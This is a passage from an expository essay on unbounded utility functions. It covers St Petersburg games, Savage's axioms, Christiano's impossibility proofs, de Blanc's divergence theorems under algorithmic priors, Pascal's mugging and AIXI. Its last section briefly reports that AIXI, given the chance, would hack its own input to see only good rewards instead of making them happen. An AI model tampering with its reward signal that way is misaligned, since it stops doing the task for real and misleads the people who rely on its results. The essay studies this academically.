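This solves the problem for only one list of prizes. The logarithm is concave, meaning that each extra ducat adds less than the one before, but it has no upper limit. If the nth prize is 2^(2^n) ducats, so that the game pays 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, the utilities are again 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and their expected value is infinite. Karl Menger made this point in 1934, and Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, credits him with noticing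 the problem that later affected Savage's theory. The same construction works for any utility function without an upper limit, because for every n we can find a prize with a utility of at least 2^n and offer it with probability 1/2^n.

Jeffrey, whose theory allows unbounded desirability as long as the totals stay finite, replied that anyone who offers the game is lying, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell answers that the problem can arise even if the agent doubts the offer. Suppose she thinks that if she wins a prize of 2^n, she has only a 1/n chance of receiving it. The expected utility is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which still grows without limit. If the chance is 1/n², the total is only about 1.64. So the total is finite only if her trust declines quickly enough as the prizes grow, and Jeffrey gives no reason to think that it does.

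Martin Smith and Frank Hong exclude the game differently. They hold that whatever an agent knows has probability 1, and that she always knows some limit on how well or badly a gamble can turn out. She might know that a coin won't land heads 100 times in a row, so any prize above 2^100 has probability zero. Goodsell objects with a dart example. Unless the dart is certain to hit one of finitely many points, the board contains infinitely many separate regions that each have a positive probability. We can then offer a prize with utility 1/p for hitting a region of probability p. Each region adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Smith and Hong would have to show that nobody could ever face this gamble, and it's hard to see why knowledge about darts should guarantee that.

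### Fishburn's proof that Savage's utilities are bounded

In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) proves that Savage's postulates imply bounded utility. He assumes that utility has no upper limit and derives a contradiction.

Savage counts every function from states to consequences as an act, so we can construct a St Petersburg game. P6 guarantees disjoint events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If utility has no upper limit, there are also consequences a₁, a₂, a₃, …, each better than the one before, with aₙ having utility at least 2^n. Let the act G yield aₙ in the nth event. (Any states left over have total probability zero, and G yields a₁ there.) Let G′ be the same act, except that it yields a₂ instead of a₁ in the first event.

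| | Event of probability 1/2 | Event of probability 1/4 | Event of probability 1/8 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | ... |
| G′ | a₂ | a₂ | a₃ | ... |

The two acts differ only on the event of probability 1/2, where G′ gives a better outcome. The sure-thing principle and P3 therefore require the agent to strictly prefer G′ to G.

P7 implies the opposite, because G is better than any single consequence c. If we replace every prize after aₙ with a₁, we get an act with finitely many consequences and an expected utility above n. When n is larger than the utility of c, this reduced act is better than c. Putting the larger prizes back can't make it worse, so G is also better than c. G is therefore better than every consequence that G′ might yield, so by P7 it is at least as good as G′. This contradicts the strict preference for G′, so utility must have an upper limit. The same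 argument with all preferences reversed shows that it has a lower limit.

P7 is plausible because we expect an act to be no better than its best possible consequence. A St Petersburg game is better than all of its consequences, so it is also better than each consequence of another such game, even when the other game is the better of the two.

Decision theorists disagree about which of Savage's assumptions is at fault. According to Wakker, most have blamed P6 and P7, but he thinks the main problem is that Savage requires the agent to rank all acts. *Utility need not be bounded* instead blames the way Savage's system and most similar ones handle infinite games.

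### Limiting the acts an agent compares

Wakker requires the agent to rank all step acts, which are acts with only finitely many possible consequences. She may also rank other acts, but for each one she must also rank some of its truncations. To truncate an act from above, we choose a limit and replace every better consequence with that limit. Truncation from below does the same for worse consequences.

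Wakker then adds two conditions to versions of Savage's postulates. First, every act must be exactly as good as some step act. Second, an act that is better than some step act must still be better after we truncate it from above at a high enough limit, and an act that is worse must still be worse after we truncate it from below at a low enough limit. Wakker calls this second condition truncation-continuity. He proves that an agent who meets all the conditions maximises expected utility, and that every act she ranks has a finite expected utility even if the utility function is unbounded.

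For example, suppose a game pays 1.5^n instead of 2^n if it lasts n tosses. The prizes have no upper limit, but the expected utility is 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + ... = 3. If we cap the prizes at 1.5^10, or about 58, the game is worth 2.89, which is still better than getting 2.8 for sure. Higher caps bring its value as close to 3 as we like. The St Petersburg game doesn't qualify because it is better than every step act, so no step act is exactly as good. Fishburn's proof no longer works, because the agent doesn't have to rank G or G′.

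Other authors have proposed similar restrictions. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gives axioms for preferences over probability distributions that imply every distribution under consideration has finite expected utility. The agent need not consider every distribution, but if she considers two, she must also consider all mixtures of them. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) relaxes Savage's requirement of a complete ranking, as Wakker does. *Utility need not be bounded* admits the St Petersburg game as a "second-class" act, much as mathematicians allow functions whose integrals are infinite, but excludes similar games in which every other prize is a loss.

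This restriction on acts is less arbitrary than it may look. If two gambles have finite expected utilities, so does any mixture of them. Learning also can't take the agent outside the permitted set. For example, if she learns that an event of probability 1/10 has occurred, the average size of her gains and losses can grow at most tenfold. The restriction also permits the normal distributions that statisticians often use, since these are unbounded but have finite expectations.

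The drawback is that the agent has to be lucky enough that her beliefs never present her with a gamble like the St Petersburg game. Nothing about her preferences explains why she couldn't have such beliefs, since each prize in the game is acceptable on its own and the game is only a mixture of those prizes. If her evidence does lead her to such a gamble, the theory doesn't determine what she should choose, even between the sweetened game and the plain one.

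### Games with the same chances and prizes

Stochastic Equivalence is Goodsell's name for the principle that two gambles are equally good if they offer the same prizes with the same chances. It conflicts with other plausible principles when utility is unbounded, as an example with one coin shows.

Suppose someone tosses the coin over and over. The early game is a St Petersburg game that starts with the first toss, and the late game is one that starts with the second. Both give a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4 and so on, so by Stochastic Equivalence they are equally good. But we can also compare them given how many tosses it takes, after the first, for the coin to land tails.

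| Tosses needed after the first | 1 | 2 | 3 | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late game | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2^n |
| Early game if the first toss lands tails | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Early game if the first toss lands heads | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2^(n+1) |
| Early game on average | 3 | 5 | 9 | 2^n + 1 |

Whatever n turns out to be, the early game is better by 1. Under the countable sure-thing principle, if one act is better than another given each of a list of possibilities, even an infinite list, it is better overall. So the early game is better, although both games offer the same prizes with the same chances. Barry Nalebuff published a version of this paradox in 1989.

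Goodsell shows that the contradiction remains even if we assume Stochastic Equivalence, and that any two gambles can be compared, only for gambles with finitely many prizes. He adds an independent game, played with a different coin, and compares it with the early game. Let n be the number of tosses in whichever of the two lasts longer. Given n, neither game can pay more than 2^n, and swapping the coins doesn't change the chances, so the games are equally good. This holds for every n, so by the countable sure-thing principle they are equally good overall. The late game is as good as the independent game for the same reason. The early and late games must then be equally good, but we have already used the same principle to show that the early game is better.

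In a related result from 2009, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, who also devised the currency example, proved that Stochastic Equivalence is incompatible with a principle that, as Goodsell reports, they hold: if two gambles are equally good, gaining one and losing the other should be worth nothing. We can see the conflict by adding a mirror game, which is the early game with heads and tails swapped on the first toss. If it takes n more tosses to get tails, the late game pays 2^n, while the early and mirror games pay 2^(n+1) and 2 in one order or the other. Their total is always 2 more than twice the late game's prize; when n is 3, for example, they pay 18 in total and the late game pays 8.

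All three games offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. If the agent were indifferent between them, she would gain nothing by swapping one late-game ticket for an early-game ticket, or a second late-game ticket for a mirror-game ticket. Yet the two swaps together give her a certain gain of 2.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane conclude that gambles with the same chances and prizes can differ in value, which has strange results. If the agent doesn't care whether heads or tails is the lucky side on the first toss, the early and mirror games must each be worth 1 more than the late game. By the same reasoning, a game that starts with the third toss is worth 1 less than the late game, and a game that starts with toss 101 is worth 100 less than the early game. Goodsell finds that a stronger version of their principle would unify much of decision theory, but thinks this probably doesn't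 justify giving up Stochastic Equivalence.

### Impossibility results for infinite mixtures

In 2022, Paul Christiano published several proofs about an agent who ranks arbitrary lotteries, including lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. The proofs don't use utility functions or expected utility. The simplest one shows that the agent's preferences can't meet three conditions at once.

- If A is better than B, then B is not better than A.
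- There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that a half chance of the next outcome, and otherwise some fixed baseline, is better than having the present outcome for certain.
- Suppose we have two lists of lotteries, possibly infinite, and each lottery on one list is better than its partner on the other. Then mixing the better lotteries is better than mixing their partners with the same chances. Christiano calls this dominance.

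Let the outcomes be 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with 0 as the baseline. The numbers are only labels, but they illustrate why a half chance of the next outcome, and otherwise 0, is better than getting the current one for certain. A half chance of 3 is worth 1.5, which is more than 1, and a half chance of 9 is worth 4.5, which is more than 3. Now take the lottery that gives 0 with chance 1/2, 1 with chance 1/4, 3 with chance 1/8 and so on, and improve every part of it by replacing each outcome with a half chance of the next.

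| Chance | Original outcome | Better replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 or 1, with equal chances |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 or 3, with equal chances |
| 1/8 | 3 | 0 or 9, with equal chances |
| 1/16 | 9 | 0 or 27, with equal chances |
| ... | ... | ... |

By dominance, the new lottery is better than the original. But adding up its chances shows that it is the same lottery. The chance of 0 is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2. The chance of 1 is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on. The lottery is therefore better than itself, which the first condition forbids.

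The proof doesn't assume that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries, or even that her preferences are transitive. So calling infinitely good lotteries incomparable doesn't avoid the conclusion unless we also give up dominance.

Christiano's next result allows outcomes to get worse without limit as well as better, and needs only a weaker form of dominance, which says that if every part of a mixture is better than a given outcome, the whole mixture is better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Suppose a lottery gives 1 with chance 1/2, −3 with chance 1/4, 9 with chance 1/8, −27 with chance 1/16 and so on. We can pair each gain with the loss after it. In the first pair, the gain of 1 is twice as likely as the loss of 3, so the pair is worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3. The pair of 9 and −27 is worth −3, and all the later pairs are also below zero, so the whole lottery must be worse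 than zero. But we can also set aside the initial gain of 1 and pair each loss with the gain after it. The pair of −3 and 9 is worth −2 + 3 = 1, and the later pairs are also above zero, so the same lottery must be better than zero, which contradicts the first result.

In a sequel, Christiano weakens dominance differently, requiring only that if every lottery in a mixture is at least as good as some alternative, the mixture is too. Someone could satisfy this principle by treating all infinitely good lotteries as equal, so he also assumes that a chance of something good is worse than having it for certain. Suppose you have played a St Petersburg game, seen your prize, and may exchange it for a half chance of playing again. However large the prize is, the half chance is better. It would then seem that you might as well exchange before you look, which makes a half chance of the game at least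 as good as the whole game and contradicts the second assumption. The same reasoning applies to a chance of one in a million.

Christiano thought it easiest to give up unbounded utility, though he admitted that people can't just decide what they care about. For anyone who can't give it up, he suggested abandoning both the use of probabilities to describe uncertainty and the idea of ranking lotteries. He later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance.

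Several readers suggested allowing only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Christiano replied that a person may face infinitely many possible decisions over a lifetime, even if each has finitely many outcomes. How that person's parents decide to raise her affects what she does in all of them, so the parents' decisions would have infinitely many possible outcomes. Another reader thought the St Petersburg game is so strange that no theory should lose much credit for handling it badly. Christiano answered that the difficulty also arises in ordinary questions. When he tried to estimate the value of faster technological progress with a utility proportional to population size, he couldn't get coherent answers.

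### Unbounded utility without dominance

Goodsell keeps unbounded utility and rejects the countable sure-thing principle. His theory retains Savage's ordinary sure-thing principle, which covers finitely many possibilities, and requires the agent to rank every pair of gambles. It also includes stochastic dominance, under which gamble A is at least as good as gamble B if, for every outcome, A is at least as likely as B to yield something better than that outcome. A is strictly better if it is also more likely to do so for some outcome. Goodsell proves that these principles are consistent with unbounded utility.

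The theory ranks the sweetened game above the plain one, as it should, and ranks the early and late games as equal. Christiano's first proof fails because the agent need not prefer a mixture to the original after improving infinitely many of its parts. She must still prefer an act that is certain to turn out better. Goodsell points out that this kind of dominance was never the source of the paradox.

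But an agent who follows the theory can expect to disagree with her future self. She is indifferent between the early and late games now, although she knows she will prefer the early game once she learns n. Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2021 that this kind of preference can cost her money. Suppose she has a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A genie offers to tell her the result and then let her pay $100 to exchange her prize for a new game. Any prize is finite, so she will pay for the exchange. She will then be $100 worse off than if she had kept her original ticket without learning the result. If she foresees this, she should pay the genie $50 not to tell her.

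A real swindler would need to offer prizes without limit, so the agent is in little practical danger. But the example is still a problem for anyone who defends the ordinary sure-thing principle by showing that people who violate it lose money. Russell and Isaacs point out that the usual defences of the principle don't depend on how many possibilities there are, so it isn't clear why we should accept it for finite lists and reject it for infinite ones. Vann McGee, Christopher Meacham, and Franz Dietrich and Christian List all think we have to accept failures of the countable principle as a surprising fact about infinity. Consistency proofs such as Goodsell's partly support this view by showing that the failure doesn't spread to the finite cases.

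His theory also leaves a lot open, because it implies the expected utility formula for gambles with finitely many outcomes but not for all gambles with infinitely many, even when their expected utilities are finite. The natural argument for extending the formula would use the countable sure-thing principle, which he has rejected.

Someone who wants more guidance could give infinite gambles infinite values that differ in size. The hyperreal numbers extend the real numbers to include infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so if H is infinite, H + 1 is larger than H. To value a game, we can cap all its gains and losses at 2^N, calculate the expected utility, and see how the result changes as N grows. With this cap, the St Petersburg game is worth N + 1, the sweetened game is worth very nearly N + 2, and a half chance of the plain game is worth (N + 1)/2. These values put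 the three games in the right order.

Even so, infinite values don't behave as we would expect. If we double every prize in the St Petersburg game, the capped value is 2N, although twice the original value would be 2N + 2. The same difference of 2 appears without the cap. The original game is an even chance between a prize of 2 and the doubled game, so its value is 1 plus half the value of the doubled game. The doubled game is therefore worth 2 less than twice the original. New numbers also don't remove Christiano's contradictions, which follow from the preferences themselves.

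For the alternating game, the capped value switches between −1/3 and −2/3 as N grows, so we can't use it to determine whether a certain loss of 1/2 would be better. A complete ranking must still compare the two. Goodsell's consistency proof uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that can settle all such cases at once. The kind he needs provably exists, but nobody can specify one in full. We therefore know that complete rankings are possible, but not which one an agent ought to have.

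Mark Colyvan, Kenny Easwaran, Luc Lauwers and Christopher Meacham accept that some infinite gambles can't be compared. This seems more honest than giving an arbitrary answer in the alternating case. But the agent may then have no reason to choose one option over another when the stakes are highest. She also still has to give up the countable sure-thing principle, because neither Christiano's first proof nor Goodsell's version with the independent game relies on a complete ranking of infinite gambles.

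### The cost of a bound

A bound on utility removes all these paradoxes, but an agent close to the bound will refuse even enormous gains at slightly worse odds. For example, the agent with ten good years wouldn't accept a 1 in 1,024 risk of losing them in exchange for a chance at a life of any length.

In 2021, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas called preferences of this kind timid. Suppose an agent who is never timid always agrees to multiply her chance of a prize by 0.999 if the prize becomes ten times as large. Each trade looks reasonable, but after 10,000 of them she has given up a guaranteed year of happy life for a 1 in 22,000 chance of 10^10,000 years, and further trades make the chance as small as we like. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless. She can avoid both timidity and recklessness only if her preferences aren't transitive, so that she accepts every trade but doesn't prefer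 the final gamble to the year she started with.

They also use McGee's 1999 argument, which Goodsell presents in terms of lives. Suppose an agent's utility is bounded, and n happy lives already bring it close to the limit. A coin toss will decide whether the world contains one happy person or 100n people, all but n of whom will die painlessly as babies. Before the toss, she can arrange either to give the person a chocolate bar if there is only one, or to save the other 99n people if there are 100n.

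Let the chocolate bar be worth 1, and let n be large enough that no number of extra lives could add more than 0.01. Choosing the chocolate adds 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 to her expected utility. Choosing the chance to save more people adds at most 1/2 × 0.01 = 0.005. She should therefore choose the chocolate, even if n is a billion and the alternative is an equal chance of saving 99 billion lives. Goodsell thinks this is ridiculous, and it's hard to disagree. Raising the bound only increases the number of people who must already be safe before saving any number of others is worth less than a chocolate bar.

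Goodsell has another example, in which there are n groups of k people. We can save one person from each group for certain, or toss a single coin and save everybody if it lands heads. For a single group with k = 3, a half chance of saving three people seems better than saving one for certain. But if the utility of saving n people is already close to the limit, the agent must save one from each group. This example is less convincing than the chocolate bar example, because the coin carries a 50% risk that everybody dies. Someone could reasonably want to avoid that risk without thinking that the extra lives have almost no value.

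Many ethical theories imply that utility is unbounded. If each happy life adds the same amount of value, and there is no limit on how many people could live, then there is no limit on utility. Utility can be unbounded even if each additional life adds less than the one before. For example, if utility grows with the square root of the number of happy lives, a hundred times as many lives are worth ten times as much, and enough lives would exceed any level of utility.

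However, some common arguments for such theories also have problems with infinite gambles. One relies on the principle that two prospects are equally good if they are equally good for each possible person, taking into account her chance of existing and how well her life would go. Goodsell calls this principle Anteriority and proves that it is incompatible with very weak assumptions about choice if there are infinitely many possible people.

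For example, suppose Plan A has a 1/2 chance of creating a group of 2 happy people, a 1/4 chance of creating a different group of 4, a 1/8 chance of creating a different group of 8, and so on. Plan B involves the same possible people. It has a 1/2 chance of creating the whole group of 2 and a random half of the group of 4, for a total of 4 people. It has a 1/4 chance of creating a random half of the group of 8 and a random quarter of the group of 16, for a total of 8, and so on. Every possible person has the same chance of existing under both plans, so Anteriority ranks the plans as equal. But Plan B creates twice as many people as Plan A at each probability, so if more happy lives are better, whoever lives them, Plan B is better.

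This removes some support for unbounded utility, but it doesn't affect the chocolate bar case, which Goodsell designed to avoid Anteriority.

Those who prefer bounded utility can set the limit so high that no choice they expect to face comes close to it. Christiano thought that an agent with a very large bound would behave quite normally, since the best way to reach an enormous gain would usually be to stay sane, keep her options open and find out more. But small probabilities can still dominate when the limit is high. If utility is proportional to the number of lives saved up to 10^30, a chance of one in 10^20 of saving that many is worth as much as saving ten billion people for certain. The bound makes the expected utility of every option finite, but the agent's choices may depend almost entirely on how much probability she gives to outcomes near the limit.

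## Unbounded utility under algorithmic priors, from 2007

Expected utility can be finite even when utility is unbounded, as long as the probabilities of the prizes shrink fast enough as their utilities grow. But the universal prior assigns some probability to everything a program can produce, including payoffs that grow much faster than their probabilities shrink.

### Short programs with enormous payoffs

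Under the universal prior, 20 extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable. But the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) that the quantities a hypothesis describes can grow much faster than its complexity. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑3 is 3^3 = 27, 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3) = 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s more than seven trillion levels high. A small program can compute 3↑↑↑3, and adding another arrow makes the program only slightly longer.

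For this reason, the universal prior contains a St Petersburg game for every computable utility function without an upper limit. Suppose the utility u(x) of a world x is computable and never negative. We can write a program that starts with c bits of instructions and then reads more bits until it reaches a 0. After reading n of these bits, it searches through possible worlds until it finds one with a utility of at least 2^n, and prints that world. The whole program has c + n bits and a weight of 2^-(c+n), so it adds at least 2^-(c+n) × 2^n = 2^-c to the expected utility. There is one such program for every n, so the total is infinite.

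As in Menger's version of the game, a utility function that grows more slowly doesn't help, because the program just has to search further.

### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a similar result for a wider class of priors. His agent faces an unknown environment, which is a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent chooses an input and the environment returns an output. So far the agent has tried finitely many inputs. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

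- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that has an output for every input and agrees with the results so far.
- Each of these hypotheses has a positive probability. If we number all programs, there is also a computable function that takes a program's number and gives a positive lower bound on the probability of the hypothesis it computes. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
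- Utility depends only on the output, and its absolute value is always at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit.

The conclusion is that the series for the expected utility of any untried input k doesn't converge.

The proof uses an extremely fast-growing function B, where B(n) is the largest output that any program numbered up to n gives for the input k, ignoring programs that never finish. B resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, which describe the most that Turing machines of a given size can do before they halt. No computable function F can stay above B. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene, we can write a program that calculates F of its own number, n, and returns the result, so B(n) is at least F(n). This must happen for infinitely many n, because otherwise adding a constant to F would give a computable function that is always above B.

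De Blanc then turns each program into a hypothesis about the environment. For inputs the agent has already tried, hypothesis G(n) repeats the known results. For any other input, it runs program n on k and returns the first number whose utility is certain to be at least as large, in absolute value, as that output. For each j, one of the programs up to number j outputs B(j), so the hypothesis built from it has a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value.

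By the second assumption, there is a computable function q such that the hypotheses built from programs up to number j all have a probability of at least 1/q(j). Since B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j, infinitely many hypotheses have a probability times utility of at least 1 in absolute value. A series with infinitely many terms of that size can't converge.

The second assumption is natural for a prior based on program length, because we can count a program's bits without running it. Some readers have still found it artificial, because it requires a lower bound on the probability of a program's hypothesis before anyone knows whether the program finishes. The theorem would not apply to an agent that made each hypothesis less probable in proportion to the utility it predicts. That agent's probabilities would have no computable lower bound, since nobody can predict how large a program's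 output will be.

### Agents that act repeatedly

The agent in the first theorem chooses a single input. A second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), covers an agent that acts and observes in an endless series of cycles. In each cycle, the environment produces a perception that depends on all the agent's actions so far. A policy specifies the agent's action after every possible history, and utility is a function of the whole infinite sequence of perceptions.

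De Blanc again assumes that every computable environment has a positive probability, with a computable lower bound. He also assumes that utility is "computably unbounded from above". This means that, for any level of utility, a program can find a finite record of perceptions that begins with what the agent has already perceived and guarantees at least that level, whatever the agent perceives later. For example, suppose utility is the number of good days before the first bad one, and zero if no bad day ever comes. A record of 50 good days followed by a bad one guarantees a utility of 50, and a longer run of good days before the bad one guarantees more.

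Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is instead computably unbounded from below, every policy's expected utility is either minus infinity or undefined. If utility is computably unbounded in both directions, expected utility is always undefined.

The proof uses environments whose output doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Each one produces a fixed sequence of perceptions that guarantees a utility of at least B(j). Since the sequence begins with everything the agent has perceived so far, the evidence can't make the environment less probable than it was at the start. The problem therefore arises under every policy, and the agent can't use expected utility to choose between them.

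### A shorter proof from dominance

For the universal prior m, the result also follows from dominance. Let u be a computable utility function that is never negative, and suppose that its expected utility, the sum of m(x)u(x) over all worlds, is at most some whole number N. Define

P(x) = m(x)u(x)/N.

The values of P sum to at most 1. P is also lower semicomputable, because we can approximate m(x) from below and multiply each approximation by u(x)/N. So P is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and m must dominate it. This means that for some constant c above zero,

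m(x) ≥ c·m(x)u(x)/N

for every world x. Every world has a positive weight, so we can divide both sides by m(x) and get u(x) ≤ N/c. The utility function is therefore bounded. If N were 3 and it took 20 bits to specify P, for example, no world could have a utility of more than about three million.

A utility function that can be negative has a positive and a negative part, and the proof applies to each. If only the positive part is unbounded, expected utility is infinite. If both are unbounded, the sum has no definite value, as in the Pasadena game. Conditioning on evidence doesn't solve this if a program can recognise the worlds that fit the evidence and utility is unbounded among them, because we can set u to zero in all other worlds and repeat the proof.

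Jeffrey's agent could have unbounded desirabilities because her probabilities fell quickly enough. With the universal prior, no computable utility function leaves room for that.

### Which assumption to give up

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid his conclusion. The simplest is to use a bounded utility function.

Another approach is to consider fewer hypotheses. An agent that excludes some computable environments may have finite expected utilities, depending on which ones it excludes. One option is to penalise programs that take a long time to run. If simulating a life takes at least one step, a program that runs for t steps contains at most t lives. Dividing its weight by t means it adds at most 2^-|p| to the expected number of lives, so the sum converges. Yudkowsky considered a penalty of this kind but doubted that explanations requiring more computation are less likely to be true. An agent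 that believed they are might conclude that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation to simulate.

The third option is to let utility depend on more than perceptions, but this doesn't help if a program can calculate how good a world is. The dominance proof doesn't involve perceptions and applies to any computable utility over worlds. De Blanc calls his own assumption, that utility depends only on perceptions, philosophically questionable. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends and not about the family and friends themselves.

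*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished note, gives a more concrete version, using a program that contains a fixed copy of all your observations so far and then simulates a long, happy life m↑↑↑m times. Specifying m takes about log m bits, so the program's weight is roughly a constant divided by m, and the number of lives grows far faster than the weight shrinks. The note assumes that only part of the computation counts as the real universe and that each additional copy of a life adds the same value. It suggests replacing the second assumption with a search for worlds of high utility, but the search might itself simulate worlds and create suffering.

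De Blanc's last option is an uncomputable utility function. His example is an agent whose utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of its perceptions. He says this utility is unbounded but has a finite expectation under any policy. The finite expectation depends on the prior. In the paper's sample prior, program number i has weight 2^-i. A typical 20-bit program is around the millionth in the list, so its weight is about 2^-1,000,000 instead of 2^-20. Under a computable policy, the complexity of what environment i produces grows only about as fast as log i, and the sum of 2^-i × log i is finite.

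With weights based on program length, the expected complexity is infinite. To print a string of L bits, a program can encode L in a self-delimiting form, which takes about 2 log L bits, and then copy the string. Each such string therefore has a weight of at least a constant times 2^-L/L². There are 2^L such strings, and at least half have a complexity of L − 1 or more, because there are too few shorter programs to print more than half of them. Together, the strings of length L add at least a constant times 1/L to the expected complexity, and the sum of 1/L over all lengths is infinite. The same argument works for perceptions that consist of L arbitrary bits followed by endless zeros.

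Other uncomputable utility functions do have finite expectations under m. One example gives world n a utility of 1/√R(n), where the worlds are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and R(n) is the total weight of world n and all later worlds. This utility is unbounded because R(n) approaches zero. A world has a utility of at least 2^k only if R(n) is at most 1/4^k, so the total weight of such worlds is also at most 1/4^k. Those with utilities between 2^k and 2^(k+1) therefore add at most 2/2^k to the expected utility. Summing over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives a total of at most 4.

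An agent with this utility function would have strange values. No program could list worlds whose guaranteed utilities rise without limit, because we could then use the list to build a computable St Petersburg game. The agent therefore couldn't value each additional happy life equally, since a program can easily list worlds with more and more happy lives.

### Pascal's mugging and the leverage penalty

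The problem can also arise with a single finite number. In Yudkowsky's original example, a stranger threatens to use powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless given five dollars. The threat is very unlikely to be true, and a program that describes such a being would be longer than the English sentence suggests. But even if the threat's probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give an unimaginably large number. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging.

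Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the mugging as a dialogue in which Pascal hands over his wallet to a mugger whose powers are finite. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, objects that Bostrom's offer of a quintillion happy days is too small to show the real difficulty, because he would give the mugger's story a probability below one in a quintillion. Even for 10^100 lives, a story complexity above 332 bits would cancel the payoff. For 10^(10^100) lives, the story's complexity would have to exceed 10^100 bits, and it is hard to see why the story would be that complex.

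Paying the mugger might also kill all those people, but this possibility cancels out the chance of saving them only if the two probabilities are almost exactly equal, and nothing guarantees that they are. The mugger's promise is slight evidence that paying would save them, and with stakes this high, even a tiny difference in probability would determine the decision.

According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a different solution in a comment on the original post. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others. If at most ten people are responsible for any such decision, and each person's fate depends on at most ten decisions, a randomly chosen person has a chance of at most 100/N of being in that position. An agent's prior probability that its own choice will affect N people should therefore be of this size. This leverage penalty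 cancels the factor of N in the payoff, so the agent can still value every life equally.

The penalty alone doesn't keep the expected number of lives saved finite. If the chance of saving N people is 1/N for every N, each possibility adds 1 to the expected number, and there are infinitely many possibilities. Yudkowsky therefore also applies the usual penalty for complexity. Each scenario then contributes roughly 2^-K, where K is its complexity, and the sum is finite.

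The penalty can also make an agent ignore overwhelming evidence. Suppose a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly and imply that our descendants could create 10^(10^100) people. Since people alive today could affect whether those descendants exist, the penalty gives the equations a probability so small that no observations could make up for it. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons like this a Pascal's Muggle. Smaller stakes don't have this effect. If the humans who have lived so far are responsible for 10^80 centuries of future life, the prior probability of being one of them is about 10^-68. Overcoming that takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room provides far more.

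The agent may still act sensibly when it can't believe the mugger. Suppose the mugger opens a fiery gap in the sky, which is a billion times more likely if his story is true than if it is false. The probability that he will save N people rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N, so paying him five dollars saves a billion lives in expectation, whatever N is. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious because the agent pays while remaining practically certain that the money will do no good. If Yudkowsky saw the sky open, he would instead conclude that he had been wrong to assign the story such a small probability.

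*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* calls the penalty a crude hack that its supporters adopt because they treat utility as fixed and so have to change the probabilities. It recommends a general policy of refusing to pay muggers, since paying attracts more of them. A reader replied that this reason fails without a penalty, because a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people outweighs any number of extra muggings.

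The criticism that the penalty merely moves the problem into the probabilities seems right. Suppose we divide each world's universal prior weight m(x) by 1 + u(x). An agent with this new prior and unbounded utility u adds up the terms m(x)u(x)/(1 + u(x)). An agent with the ordinary universal prior and the bounded utility u/(1 + u) adds up the same terms, so if neither rescales its weights, they make the same choices. The first agent no longer has a universal prior, because there is no limit to how far its weights fall below m. This is why it can reject a simple theory that fits all the evidence.

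Yudkowsky suggests that the combined penalty might mean that each universe has a total amount of reality that depends on the length of its program and is divided among its parts. This interpretation supports the same conclusion, because a universe with N parts then contributes its weight times their average value, which is bounded if the value of each part is.

### Bounded reward in AIXI

AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, avoids divergence by design. In cycle t it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward r_t. Its beliefs are a mixture of all lower semicomputable environments, each with a weight of 2^-K, where K is its complexity. These weights depend on the reference machine, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the choice of machine as a big open question. AIXI follows the policy with the highest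 expected value of

γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + ...

where the discount factors γ_t are never negative and have a finite sum.

This total is bounded because the rewards are discounted and come from a finite set. If they lie between 0 and 1 and γ_t = 2^-t, for example, the total also lies between 0 and 1. Without discounting, a reward of 1 in every cycle would add up to infinity. Discounting wouldn't be enough if the rewards had no limit, because a program can always output a reward large enough to cancel a computable discount.

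AIXI has the limitation that de Blanc noticed, since its rewards are part of what it perceives. In 2012 Alex Mennen proposed *a utility maximizing varient of aixi* because the original agent, given the chance, would hack its own input to see only good things instead of making them happen. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, replaces the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function of the history of actions and perceptions. Continuity means that if two histories agree for long enough, their utilities are close.

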